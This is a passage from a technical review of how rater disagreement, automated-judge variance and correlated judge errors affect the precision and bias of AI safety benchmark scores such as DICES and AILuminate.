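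The exception in the table is the set of job tweets with twelve categories, where 100 labels per item was best for accuracy. Pandita and colleagues found the same tendency in artificial data with uneven categories, where the best number of labels per item for accuracy was 1 with two categories, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. More categories make it harder to identify the most common label from a few votes. This reason for adding raters is weak in a safety test that only labels each item as a violation or not, because there are just two categories.

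Korn and Welty conclude from these results that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few, and that testers often need more than ten to capture the range of human opinion. For testers who only want to know whether a model matches the majority, they recommend adding items rather than raters. They also say that about 1,000 labels can be enough if testers balance the number of items against the number of raters per item to suit the measure.

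The advice on raters is easy to misapply. At 80 labels per item, a budget of 500 labels covers only about six conversations. Six are enough in the simulation because the damage to model B falls on the items at random, so almost any six will show it. Real models fail on particular kinds of request, and six conversations could not cover AILuminate's 12 hazard categories. If a third of all conversations were clearly unsafe, a violation rate estimated from six random conversations would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points, however many people rated each one.

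The recommended number of labels per item also depends on the choice of statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the lowest p-value, total variation generally did best with one to ten labels per item.

A violation rate is an average over items, so a team with a fixed budget will usually gain more from labelling new items than from adding a tenth label to existing ones. The team can still use many raters, since 100 raters can divide 2,000 items among themselves and give each item one label. More than ten labels per item are useful when the team wants to measure how much people disagree, or to check whether an automated judge reproduces that disagreement.

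### Keeping track of raters across items

Both of these studies treated labels on different items as unrelated. This would be reasonable if every label came from a different person, but in most projects each rater labels many items. In May 2026, Pandita, Korn and colleagues used a multi-level bootstrap that keeps each rater's labels together (*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*).

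Suppose a strict rater and a lenient one have both labelled the same 100 conversations. If the computer draws a new label for each conversation separately, it will pick the strict rater about half the time, and the two raters' habits will largely cancel. If it draws one rater and uses that rater's labels throughout, the whole simulated evaluation will be strict or lenient. The second procedure is closer to what happens when a team hires one rater.

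The researchers applied both procedures to DICES. The toxicity data required a different method because the same raters had labelled all 20 comments in a batch. For that data, the researchers drew batches first, then comments within each batch, then raters from those who had worked on it. The table gives the smallest budget at which they could detect the damaged model by accuracy.

| Dataset | Damage (ε) | Labels drawn item by item | Raters kept together |
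|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 0.3 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES | 0.2 | 25,000 | not reached with 50,000 |
| Stanford toxicity | 0.3 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Stanford toxicity | 0.2 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

At the higher level of damage, the DICES budgets look the same under both resampling methods, but the p-values differ. With 5,000 labels, the p-value is 0.019 when the simulation draws labels item by item and 0.045 when it resamples whole raters. Chance in the simulation probably does not explain this gap, because with 1,000 repetitions it would give the difference a standard error of roughly 0.008, less than a third of the gap. It is less certain that the higher p-value is really below 0.05.

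On the toxicity data, the budget rises fivefold at both levels of damage. The researchers tried only nine budgets, with none between 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase at ε = 0.3 could be from about twofold to tenfold. Even at twofold, a study planned as if labels were independent would collect only about half the labels it needed.

Measures of the full spread of opinion also needed more labels per item when resampling kept raters together. For mean absolute error, the best number of labels per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data. Pandita and colleagues conclude that people who build evaluation datasets should seriously consider using more raters per item.

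The new results only partly fit the rule that labelling more items improves accuracy more than adding labels per item. *Forest vs Tree* had found that 1,000 labels, with one per conversation, were enough on DICES at ε = 0.3. The 2026 study needed 5,000, and the best split was 40 labels on each of 125 conversations. Keeping raters together does not explain the change, because 40 was also the best number when the study drew labels item by item. A more likely cause is that the 2026 study drew from the real labels instead of a fitted distribution. When people disagree about a conversation, a single label often differs from the majority label. For the toxicity data, one label per comment was still best for accuracy.

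The size of DICES limits what resampling can show. Simulating an evaluation with 50,000 items and one label per item means reusing each of the 350 conversations about 143 times. Drawing 100 raters from a pool of 123, with repeats allowed, gives only about 69 different people. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that drawing more labels than a pool contains is a poor substitute for a larger pool.

The damaged model is also artificial because its errors are random, whereas a real automated judge may repeatedly misread one clause of a policy. Both simulated models' verdicts also vary as much as a new group of people's would, but a real judge tends to give the same verdict when it rates an item again.

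The p-values also do not give the share of a score's variance that comes from raters, because a p-value depends on the size of the difference between the models as well as the amount of noise. Damaging model B more would lower both DICES p-values even if the raters stayed the same. If the simulated scores follow a normal distribution, the change from 0.019 to 0.045 means noise rose by about a fifth relative to the difference between the models. That is a noticeable loss of precision, but it does not show how much of the noise comes from raters and how much from items. To separate the two, analysts would need to estimate the variance components directly, which the crossed design of DICES permits.

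### How much individual raters differ

Rasch models, which come from educational testing, give a more direct picture of raters' habits. Niu, Bradley and colleagues, in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, applied one to a random subset of DICES with five raters and 100 conversations. Each rater had answered "no", "unsure" or "yes" to six summary questions about safety. The model compares the probabilities of neighbouring answers:

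ln(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = B − D − C − Fₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability of answer k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the answer one step lower. B is the conversation's tendency to attract higher answers, D is the difficulty of getting a higher answer on the question, C is the rater's severity, and Fₖ is the threshold between the two answers. The logarithm puts all of these on one scale, measured in logits.

The word "severe" is misleading here. In an exam, a severe marker gives low scores, but in DICES a low score means little harm. The "most severe" rater in this analysis therefore flagged the least and was the most lenient towards the chatbot.

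The five raters' inclination to see harm ranged from −0.83 to 1.66 logits. This difference of 2.49 logits means that the most inclined rater had about 12 times the odds of the least inclined rater of choosing the higher of two neighbouring answers. If the least inclined rater had a 10% chance of choosing "unsure" over "no", the most inclined would have a 57% chance on the same question and conversation.

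Each rater was also fairly consistent. The raters' fit statistics, which compare each rater's answers with the model's predictions, were within the usual limits. But pairs of raters gave exactly the same answer only 28% to 63% of the time. Together, these results suggest that much of the disagreement came from lasting differences in standards, which do not average out when the same people label more conversations.

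Niu and colleagues report a separation reliability of 0.99, which means that the raters applied different standards, not that their labels were reliable. The differences between the raters' standards were large compared with the error in estimating each one, so the analysis could distinguish them very precisely. The paper's claim that the five raters fall into at least ten distinct levels of severity cannot be literally true.

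The precision is probably overstated as well. One of the six questions was the overall safety rating, which Aroyo and colleagues had calculated from the answers to the others. The model treats it as separate evidence, so it counts some answers twice. The six questions also measured more than one kind of harm, so one severity figure per rater is a simplification.

Five raters are too few to describe the whole pool. If raters' severities follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the variance between raters would run from about a third to eight times the estimate. Niu and colleagues say they chose their five raters from the original pool of 123. If they did not first exclude the 19 careless raters, a random sample of five would include at least one of them 57% of the time. The rater who found almost no harm may have had a high threshold or may have carelessly clicked "no".

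### Disagreement as error or as opinion

Many of these researchers would object to calling such differences error. Aroyo and colleagues deliberately write of "diversity" among raters instead of "bias". They argue that people's backgrounds shape what they consider unsafe, and that a model intended for a varied public may need to reflect those differences. They therefore recruited raters to balance age and ethnic groups so that they could study how opinions varied. Korn and Welty similarly argue that not every item has one right label when the question is subjective. On this view, a majority vote can discard a minority's well-founded objection to an insult that others did not notice.

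This objection is persuasive for many of the DICES questions, such as whether an answer is unfair to a group, but it does not cover every difference between raters. Aroyo and colleagues removed 15% of the pool for poor work, which makes sense only if some labels were simply bad. They acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate sincere disagreement from rater error, a poorly designed task or unclear items. Differences between ethnic groups are also hard to describe. By one measure, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than the other groups did, but by two others, White raters did.

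Even if the strict and lenient raters in the earlier example all gave honest opinions, the score would be just as uncertain, because it would still depend on who was asked. Hiring ten raters of each kind, instead of 20 at random, would remove this source of variation, but testers would need to know in advance who was strict.

Testers who treat differences between raters as opinion have to say whose opinion the score is meant to represent and include that variation in the error bar. They could also report a separate rate for each demographic group, although smaller groups would have wider error bars.

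Where a written policy sets the standard, testers can instead treat labels that depart from it as errors. This choice matters a lot in DICES, where trust and safety experts also labelled all 350 conversations. Their verdict differed from the raters' majority on 34% of them. Only the experts judged the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority did in 4%, so the experts' violation rate was 26 percentage points higher. The standard error of that gap due to the choice of conversations is only 2.8 points.

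Aroyo and colleagues planned for about half of the conversations to be unsafe. If the experts' labels matched that plan, the majority vote had a sensitivity of about 40% and a specificity of 92% when measured against them. The violation rate for the same conversations would then be 50% according to the experts, 24% by majority vote and 33% as a share of all individual ratings. The majority rate is lower than the share of ratings because a conversation that 40% of raters consider unsafe counts as safe in a majority vote. More raters would make the 24% and the 33% more precise, but would not bring either closer to the experts' figure.

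## Variance studies of automated safety judges

Labelling the 350 DICES conversations took people roughly 1,400 hours. Few teams can spend that long on every new model, so automated judges now do most of the labelling in large safety tests. When one judge labels a whole test, its strictness affects every label, so if comparable judges differ in strictness with a ρ of only 0.01, its labels provide at most as much information as 100 independent ones. AILuminate used a group of models as judges in version 1.0, but since version 1.2 it has used one evaluator that MLCommons trained and that always gives the same label to the same answer, according to Messing.

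### Three judges and 141 answers

Messing's April 2026 study has the most detailed variance estimates for safety judges. He calls his framework total evaluation error, after total survey error, and builds it on generalizability theory. He used 36 public AILuminate prompts, each answered by four models (GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1). Dropping three refusals left 141 items.

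Three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) labelled every answer as safe or unsafe. Each judge used five wordings of the instructions and three settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output. The study ran each combination eight times, producing 50,760 labels. On average, the judges labelled 5.8% of the answers unsafe.

Disagreement between judges about particular items (the item-by-judge term) accounted for about 44% of the variance of a single label. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 28%, and the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 5%.

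MLCommons, which runs AILuminate, funded the work. The three judges were general-purpose models rather than the benchmark's own evaluator, so the results do not measure the error in official AILuminate grades.

### From single labels to the final score

The 44% is a share of the variance of single labels, not of the score. The score averages over 141 items and three judges, which divides the item-by-judge term by 423. Adding items therefore reduces this term, even though it comes from the judges. Messing calculated that doubling the items would cut the variance of the score by 38.7%, more than any other change he considered. Five more repetitions would cut it by less than 0.1%. Using one judge instead of three would more than double the variance.

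That calculation gave the score a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, treating the judges' average strictness as fixed. This is reasonable for a team that only wants to know how these three judges would rate more answers, but the standard error does not include any difference in strictness between this panel and another.

A revised version of the paper includes differences in average strictness, which become the largest source of variance in the score. The table compares the two calculations. Some entries are approximate because they are calculated from the published components.

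| Source of variance | Share for a single label | Share for the score, strictness left out | Share for the score, strictness included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between items | 22% | 45% | 25% |
| Judges disagree about particular items | 44% | 30% | 17% |
| Judges react differently to the wording | about 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Judges differ in overall strictness | left out | left out | 44% |
| Repeated runs and everything else | 33% | 3% | 2% |

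The published figures imply that the judges' flag rates had a standard deviation of about two percentage points. This variation accounts for less than 1% of the variance of a single label, but it is a large part of the score's variance because adding judges reduces it and adding items does not. Including it raises the standard error from 1.4 to about 1.9 points. It also changes the advice, since adding judges now reduces the score's variance more than adding items does. The three judge-related components together make up 73% of the score's variance, and between 68% and 83% when any one judge is dropped.

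The small figure for wording is also misleading. No wording made all the judges much stricter or more lenient, but a wording that raised one judge's flag rate could lower another's. If a team uses only one judge and one wording, its results include this effect in full.

The same components give a rough forecast for a larger test. With one judge, one wording and 12,000 answers, the standard error would be about 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.2 from the ordinary formula. Dividing the answers among three judges would reduce it to about 1.9 points with no extra labels. Three judges give only a very rough estimate of how much judges differ, but even at the low end of a 95% interval, differences in strictness alone would contribute about one point, five times the ordinary standard error. The forecast treats the judge as an arbitrary pick from similar models, so it does not suit testers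 who chose their judge by checking it against verified labels.

### How often ordinary intervals miss

Messing also computed an ordinary 95% interval for each of the 45 combinations of judge, wording and temperature. The average of the whole experiment fell inside 80% of these intervals, compared with 93% of the wider intervals from his method.

All 45 combinations labelled the same 141 answers, so the choice of answers cannot explain any of the misses. He attributes the gap in coverage to the item-by-judge term. That seems wrong, because this term adds scatter between items, which an ordinary standard error already includes. Shifts in a judge's overall flag rate, including shifts that depend on the wording, are a more likely cause. The target was also the panel's own average, so if all three judges were too lenient, an interval could contain the target and still miss the true violation rate.

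A simulation shows why coverage gets worse as a test grows. Each simulated evaluation uses one randomly chosen judge, wording and temperature, which together shift every score in the evaluation. This shift has a standard deviation of about 0.23 on the scoring scale, regardless of the number of items. With 20 items, the ordinary interval extends about 0.15 either side of the measured average and contains the true value 45% of the time. With 2,000 items, it extends only 0.015 either side and contains the true value 5% of the time.

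Accounting for variation in wording raises coverage to about 52%, adding variation between judges raises it to 84%, and adding temperature restores the intended 95%. These percentages come from a simulation and do not describe real safety tests. The simulation started from ratings of political ideology, and Messing then rescaled the effects of judge, wording and temperature to similar sizes so that the effect of omitting each one would be visible.

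Coverage declines less in his Chatbot Arena results, which use real judge scores. It was reasonable with 100 comparisons between model answers but fell to 78% with 2,000.

### How stable the 44% is

The item-by-judge share depends on which judges take part. In a separate test, nine judges in three groups labelled 24 AILuminate items. The share was 23.8% for the original three judges, 28.3% for three open-weight models and 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that the disagreement is not a side effect of mixing strong and weak judges. The result points that way, but at a violation rate near 6%, only one or two of the 24 items would be violations, so disagreement over a couple of answers could account for much of the difference between the groups.

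Overall strictness also varied more among the three newer judges. It accounted for 4.0% of the variance of a single label, compared with 0.1% for the original three on the same items. A share of 4.0% would limit one judge's labels, however many there are, to the equivalent of 25 independent ones, while 0.1% would raise that limit to 1,000. The data are too limited to choose between these figures, but using better models does not seem to guarantee that judges will be similarly strict.

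The item-by-judge share also depends on the statistical model, rising from 44% to 87% on a logit scale, which measures the logarithm of the odds. This scale stretches differences near zero and one, so a change from 1% to 2% is 0.70 logits, but a change from 50% to 51% is only 0.04. The 87% also implies that a judge's reaction to a particular item often multiplies the odds of a flag by hundreds of thousands. In practice, each judge gives nearly the same label every time it sees the same answer. The 44% is the more useful figure for a safety score because a violation rate is a plain share of answers.

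Another reason for caution about the shares is that the analysis treats the 141 items as unrelated, although they come from only 36 prompts. If a prompt tends to produce violations in all four models, the choice of prompts contributes more variance than the table shows, up to almost four times as much. Correcting for this would reduce the judges' share in a test of this size, but would make little difference with thousands of prompts.

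### A comparison with nine people

Messing had human labels for a different task, in which nine people judged whether each of 50 model answers about state institutions was favourable to the country concerned. Agreement between individual raters was modest (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38), but by a standard formula the average of all nine had a reliability of 9 × 0.38/(1 + 8 × 0.38) = 0.85. A second group of nine similar people would therefore give similar averages, although both groups could share a misreading.

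Individual automated judges matched the human majority on 76.3% of the answers. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80.2%, a gain of about two answers in 50. More than four fifths of the mismatches remained, presumably because the judges made many of the same mistakes or because the human raters disagreed with each other.

Disagreement between judges was a better predictor of mistakes. The judges matched the human majority on every answer in the third with the least variation between judges and settings, and on 54.6% of answers in the third with the most. A team with little money for human checking could start with the disputed answers, as long as it also checks a random sample of the rest. These rates may not carry over to safety judgements, because country favourability is more a matter of opinion than many safety rules are.

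### What benchmarks report

Messing surveyed ten well-known benchmarks and three studies that used language models to label text. Four benchmarks (AlpacaEval, HELM, Chatbot Arena and Arena-Hard) report an interval that accounts for the choice of items. Four use automated judges (AlpacaEval, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AILuminate), and none publishes an interval that accounts for the choice of judge. Ghosh and colleagues describe an error band for AILuminate based on its evaluator's mistakes, but the public leaderboard shows only a grade. MT-Bench does not fix the version of its judge, so two scores from different months may come from different judges.

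Some intervals omit other sources of variation as well as the judge. OpenAI calculates the intervals in its system cards by resampling the model's attempts at each problem while keeping the problems the same, and it acknowledges that this can make the intervals too narrow. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, also include only variation between attempts. They separate 4 of 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none remained separate when Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent. Terminal-Bench has no automated judge, so the problem is not limited to judge error. AILuminate is the only safety benchmark among the ten, so the survey describes general practice in model evaluation more than safety testing.

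### Other measurements of judge error

A score's variance can change little even when labelling errors are large and run in opposite directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested three small open models, with seven billion parameters each, as labellers of tweets. Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3.1% of acceptable ones. Mistral wrongly flagged 60.4% of tweets that contained no hate speech. If 10% of tweets were offensive, Zephyr would label about 5.5% as offensive. If 10% were hateful, Mistral would wrongly flag 54% of all tweets.

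These models are far weaker than the judges in a serious safety test, and the two rates come from different tasks. The direction of the errors is more instructive than their size. A team that replaces one judge with another cannot assume that the new score will err in the same direction, and averaging the scores of two judges that err in opposite directions would give a figure that depends on which error was larger. The study also tried four ways of prompting the models, including a safety reminder and a request to reason step by step, but none worked for all three models.

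The judge's influence also depends on how different the tested models are. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compared models of three sizes, some with their safety training intact and some altered to remove refusals. The identity of the tested model explained more variance than the judge in every comparison. But among the safe models alone, the judge's partial eta-squared was 0.69. Partial eta-squared is the share of variance a factor explains after excluding the variance explained by other factors, so the shares for different factors can add up to more than one. The paper argues that 0.69 overstates the problem for comparisons between models, because a judge's general strictness cancels out when models are compared.

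Random variation between repeated runs matters much less to a violation rate than to the verdict on a single answer. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it made up 44.7% of the variance when judges scored single answers on a general task, which is a concern for anyone relying on a single verdict. This noise is mostly independent across answers, so it averages out over a long test. In Messing's data, it made up 28% of the variance in a single label but less than 0.5% of the variance in the score. Making a judge deterministic therefore removes one of the least important sources of error in the score.

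### Do different judges make the same mistakes?

If every judge in a variance study wrongly flags the same answer, the study counts their shared error as a real difference in quality between items. The large studies that have checked for shared errors against trusted labels mostly covered tasks other than safety.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine judges about 1,000 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The design-effect formula turns this average into an effective number of judges:

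9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, which no voting rule can correct. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. Some of the 51 may be errors in the reference labels, in which case the true correlation is somewhat lower.

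Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate frontier models, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored shared errors. Hossain and colleagues also distinguish errors that most judges share from those confined to a smaller group. Different voting methods suit the two patterns, so the researchers advise using trusted examples to choose a method before applying it to new data.

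This finding about frontier models seems to conflict with Messing's 24 safety items, on which the newest judges disagreed most, but the two results concern different tasks and quantities. Judges can disagree often about borderline answers and still make the same mistakes elsewhere. Averaging several judges reduces the effect of their disagreements but does not correct the mistakes they share.

Using a different type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with two specialised models that grade work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, and both kinds of judge graded work lower than the human raters did. Possible reasons include overly literal reading, conventions missing from the rubric and similar training, but the study could not separate them.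 If missing conventions are the cause, a clearer policy would help more than another judge.

A judge can also share mistakes with the model it is testing. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have chosen the same one. In a safety test, a judge could similarly pass dangerous advice because it and the tested model both misclassify the advice as harmless. The judge's sensitivity would then be lower for related models, and its error would no longer cancel when testers compare two developers' models.

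*LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* provides the clearest example of a bias shared across judges. Ahmed, Sahai and Leong had 14 models judge feedback that the same models had written on 366 faulty programs from school programming lessons. The judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught fewer than 25% of the errors. Majority voting makes this leniency worse. If three judges each caught 25% of violations and made independent errors, their majority would catch only about 16%.

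## Relabelling and error estimates in published safety evaluations

The judges of school programs let too many faults through. AILuminate's version 1.0 judge is instead built to err towards false alarms, because its designers wanted to catch the few violations that safety-trained systems still produce. Ghosh and colleagues also describe bounds on the resulting error, so the benchmark is a good place to check how labelling mistakes are handled in a published safety score.

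### How AILuminate's judge leans

Each model in the judge's ensemble gives the probabilities that an answer is safe or unsafe. MLCommons measures the model's uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p, which is 0.69 when they are equal and 0.06 when one of them is 99%. Adjusting a threshold on the entropy changes the balance between false alarms and missed violations. For example, a rule could count every "safe" verdict with high entropy as unsafe. MLCommons keeps secret how it combines the models' verdicts, so that developers cannot build the method into their own systems to get a perfect score. It chose the method for its low rate of missed violations and its repeatable results.

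That priority suits a filter, which has to stop individual harmful answers, better than it suits estimating a rate. Suppose 1% of answers are violations, and a stricter setting cuts the judge's false-safe rate from 10% to 5% but raises its false-unsafe rate from 2% to 3%. The judge then catches additional violations equal to 0.05% of all answers, but wrongly flags another 0.99%.

The human raters had the opposite instruction. They must assume benign intent, and may refer an answer for review only if they cannot decide. Raters therefore tend to label ambiguous answers acceptable, while the judge tends to label them violations. When MLCommons compares the judge with human labels, each such disagreement counts as a false alarm, even though the judge would have been right under a slightly different guideline. The judge's measured false-unsafe rate thus depends partly on how raters are instructed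 to break ties.

Another guideline makes labelling easier by narrowing the question. For medical, legal, financial and election matters, raters check only whether an answer contains advice and whether it has a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true. Raters will rarely disagree about whether there is a disclaimer, but harmful medical advice that comes with one still counts as acceptable. Even if raters made almost no errors in this category, the score would be a poor guide to harm.

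MLCommons tuned the judge using answers that several AI systems had given to prompts from its practice set. Three raters labelled each answer, but Ghosh and colleagues report neither an agreement coefficient for the raters nor a comparison between the two companies that employed them. If the companies had received answers at random, MLCommons could have compared the two companies as Mahalanobis compared his survey teams. A difference between their labels too large to be due to chance would mean that the judge had learned a mixture of two readings of the policy.

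Ghosh and colleagues suggest having more people label each answer. If each rater errs independently on 10% of items, using five raters instead of three would cut the error rate of the majority label from 2.8% to 0.9%, but would take two thirds more labour.

### What the error bands cover

Ghosh and colleagues put an upper and a lower bound on each score. The upper bound comes from the judge's false-safe rate, because missed violations would have raised the score, and the lower bound comes from its false-unsafe rate. They do not report either rate, so readers cannot recompute the bounds.

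When the true violation rate is 1%, the judge from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, gives a measured rate of 2.88%. Subtracting the false alarms gives the band's lower bound, 0.90%, and adding the misses gives its upper bound, 2.98%. The true rate is inside the band but near the bottom, so a reader who took the midpoint would get 1.94%, almost twice the true rate. If MLCommons knows both error rates well enough to draw the band, it can also use them in the Rogan–Gladen formula to report a corrected rate.

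The error bands are wider for worse systems. Ghosh and colleagues attribute this to false-unsafe errors being much more common than false-safe ones. With fixed error rates, however, false-unsafe errors become slightly rarer as a system gets worse, because it gives fewer acceptable answers that could be wrongly flagged. When the true rate of unsafe answers rises from 1% to 10%, false-unsafe errors fall from 1.98 percentage points to 1.80, while false-safe errors rise from 0.10 to 1.00, so it is the false-safe errors that widen the band. The explanation would hold if MLCommons had applied the false-unsafe rate only to flagged answers, which worse systems have more of, or if the judge is less accurate on worse systems' answers.

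Ghosh and colleagues offer as an observation that judge error is the largest source of error, but they publish no comparison with the error from the choice of prompts or the randomness of the answers. The claim is still easy to believe for the overall score. At a true unsafe rate of 1%, a false-unsafe rate of about 0.2% is enough for the bias to match the sampling error, and they describe their judge's false-unsafe rate as high.

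The benchmark also grades each of the 12 hazard categories, with only 1,000 prompts apiece. At that size, the false-unsafe rate has to reach about 0.4% before the bias matches the sampling error of the score. But grades depend on the ratio of the system's score to the reference system's, which is noisy when the counts are small. Suppose both systems would have 2.88% of their responses flagged in the long run. Each would have about 29 flags in one category, and if the flags are independent, the ratio could easily fall anywhere from 0.60 to 1.66. A ratio of 1.5 or more lowers the grade from "Good" to "Fair", and the choice of prompts alone gives the system about a 6% chance of that. Over all 12,000 prompts, the range is only 0.86 to 1.16. Both systems answer the same prompts, which probably makes the ratio somewhat steadier than this calculation suggests.

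Category grades also contain an error that comes from how MLCommons assigns violations to categories, not from raters or sampling. Raters decide whether an answer breaks any part of the policy, but MLCommons counts the violation under the prompt's category. If a model responds to a prompt about defamation by helping with fraud, the violation counts against its defamation grade.

An appendix to the AILuminate paper lists ways in which a benchmark can fail, with possible remedies that its authors mark as adopted or not. Some entries are hard to square with the main text:

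| Remedy marked as adopted | What other evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| The judge reliably achieves a low rate of false alarms | The main text describes the false-unsafe rate as high |
| Confidence measures shown to users account for disagreement between raters | The error bands use only the judge's two error rates |
| Results appear with prominent uncertainty estimates | Messing found that the public leaderboard shows only a grade |

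The conflict over false alarms may come from wording, since a false-unsafe rate of 2% is low for a classifier but very high compared with a violation rate of 1%. Either way, the appendix is weak evidence of what MLCommons did, because it is a pre-release questionnaire with entries dated 30 January 2015, five years before MLCommons began.

### Whether the reference system cancels the bias

Below "Excellent", AILuminate's grades depend on the ratio of a system's score to the reference system's. A ratio of 0.5 or less is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and anything higher is "Poor". The reference system combines the two best-scoring systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and its score is the worse of their two scores.

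Ghosh and colleagues claim that a shared bias does little harm to grades. This holds for missed violations, because they multiply both scores by the same factor, which cancels when one score is divided by the other. If the judge missed 10% of violations and never raised a false alarm, true rates of 1% and 2% would become 0.9% and 1.8%, and the ratio would still be 0.50. False alarms pull the ratio towards one. With the judge from the examples, the two systems score 2.88% and 3.76%, so the ratio becomes 0.77 and the grade falls from "Very Good" to "Good". MLCommons accepted more false alarms, the error that distorts the ratio, in exchange for fewer missed violations.

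The distortion affects every grade. The table shows which true violation rates lead to each one when the reference system's true rate is 2%.

| Grade | True rate, perfect judge | True rate, judge with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.1% or less | no system can earn it |
| Very Good | up to 1% | no system can earn it |
| Good | 1% to 3% | 0% to 4.1% |
| Fair | 3% to 6% | 4.1% to 10.5% |
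| Poor | 6% or more | 10.5% or more |

With this judge, a system with no violations would still score 2.00%. That is 0.53 times the reference score of 3.76%, just above the limit of half for "Very Good", so the system would be graded "Good". A system with twice the reference's violation rate would also be graded "Good". No system could earn "Very Good" unless the reference system's true violation rate were at least 2.3%. The real judge may be much better than this one, and the published grades give some evidence on that, because a system can earn "Very Good" only if the judge's false alarms on its answers amount to no more than half the reference score.

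Ghosh and colleagues set the threshold for "Excellent" beyond what systems then achieved, to encourage progress. But if the false-unsafe rate is above 0.1%, even a perfectly safe system can't be expected to reach the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, MLCommons would need about 3,000 verified acceptable answers, none of which were labelled unsafe.

The examples so far give the judge the same error rates for both systems, which is the most favourable case for the cancellation argument. MLCommons's choice of reference makes equal error rates less likely. It picks the open systems with the lowest scores, and a system can score low partly because the judge seldom wrongly flags answers written in its style. Suppose a system and the reference both have a true rate of 1%, but the judge wrongly flags 2% of the system's acceptable answers and only 1% of the reference's.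 The system then scores 2.88% and the reference 1.89%, a ratio of 1.52, so the system gets "Fair" although it is as safe as the reference.

The AILuminate appendix names this danger and proposes analysing the judge's failures and disclosing any bias for every system. Ghosh and colleagues also chose an ensemble partly to avoid a judge that favours its own developer's models. The evidence for such favouritism in safety tests is suggestive at best. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) had a second judge, GPT-4o, label 150 answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had already judged. Both judges rated Claude 4.5 Opus safe 40% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 3 Pro safe 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. If the answers were divided evenly among the three models in the study, the difference is four answers out of 50.

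People could remove false alarms with little labour by checking every flagged answer. The appendix also lists this option as not adopted. In the running example the judge flags 346 of 12,000 answers, so three raters would give about 1,040 labels, which would take 17 hours at a minute each. Labelling all the answers would take them 600 hours. Perfect raters would confirm 108 violations, giving a score of 0.90%, which is below the true 1% only because the judge missed some violations. The method depends on the judge's high sensitivity. If the judge had missed half the violations, the score would be 0.5%.

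Rater error would then determine which systems get the top grade, "Excellent". The judge would raise 240 false alarms on a faultless system. If three raters each wrongly confirm 10% of them, independently, the majority confirms about seven, and the system gets the top grade with a score of 0.06%. If all three misread the same clause and wrongly confirm the same 10%, the score is 0.2% and the system misses the grade.

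All of this concerns version 1.0, which used an ensemble. According to Messing, versions since 1.2 have used a single evaluator, so error rates measured on the ensemble do not apply to them.

### Rechecking the human labels

Estimates of a judge's error rate depend on the accuracy of the human labels it is compared with, and some evaluators now check those labels too. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had reviewers relabel, blind, the 84 of 600 answers on which the judge and the first human label had disagreed. This changed 18 of the human labels.

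Blind relabelling is good practice, but rechecking only the disputed labels can raise the judge's agreement with the human labels and can never lower it. With two possible labels, any change to a disputed human label makes it match the judge's. In this evaluation, agreement rose from 86% to 89%. Any answers that the judge and the first rater both got wrong are among the 516 undisputed ones, which nobody rechecked, and correcting the human label on one of those would have lowered agreement. If reviewers had also changed 18 of the undisputed labels (3.5%), agreement would have returned to 86%.

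The reviewers changed 18 labels, which is 21% of the disputed labels and 3% of all 600. Neither figure measures the raters' overall error rate. The disputed labels are likely to be the hardest, so 21% is probably too high. The 3% is a minimum for the share of first labels that the reviewers would have changed if they had checked all 600. To estimate the rest, evaluators can relabel a random sample of the undisputed answers, mixed in with the disputed ones so that reviewers cannot tell them apart. If 100 undisputed answers produced no changes, up to about 3% of the 516 undisputed labels could still be wrong. That is around 15 labels, nearly as many as the reviewers changed.

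The way evaluators report a check can also mislead. Said and Sani compared their judge with human labels on 270 answers and reported a "false positive rate" of 3.7% and a "false negative rate" of 9.6%. These rates and the 86.7% agreement add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all 270 answers, which makes 10 false alarms and 26 misses. The reported precision (the share of flags that were right) was 94.4%, which implies about 75 acceptable answers and 195 violations. The conventional false-unsafe rate (10 of the 75 acceptable answers) and false-safe rate (26 of the 195 violations) are therefore both about 13%.

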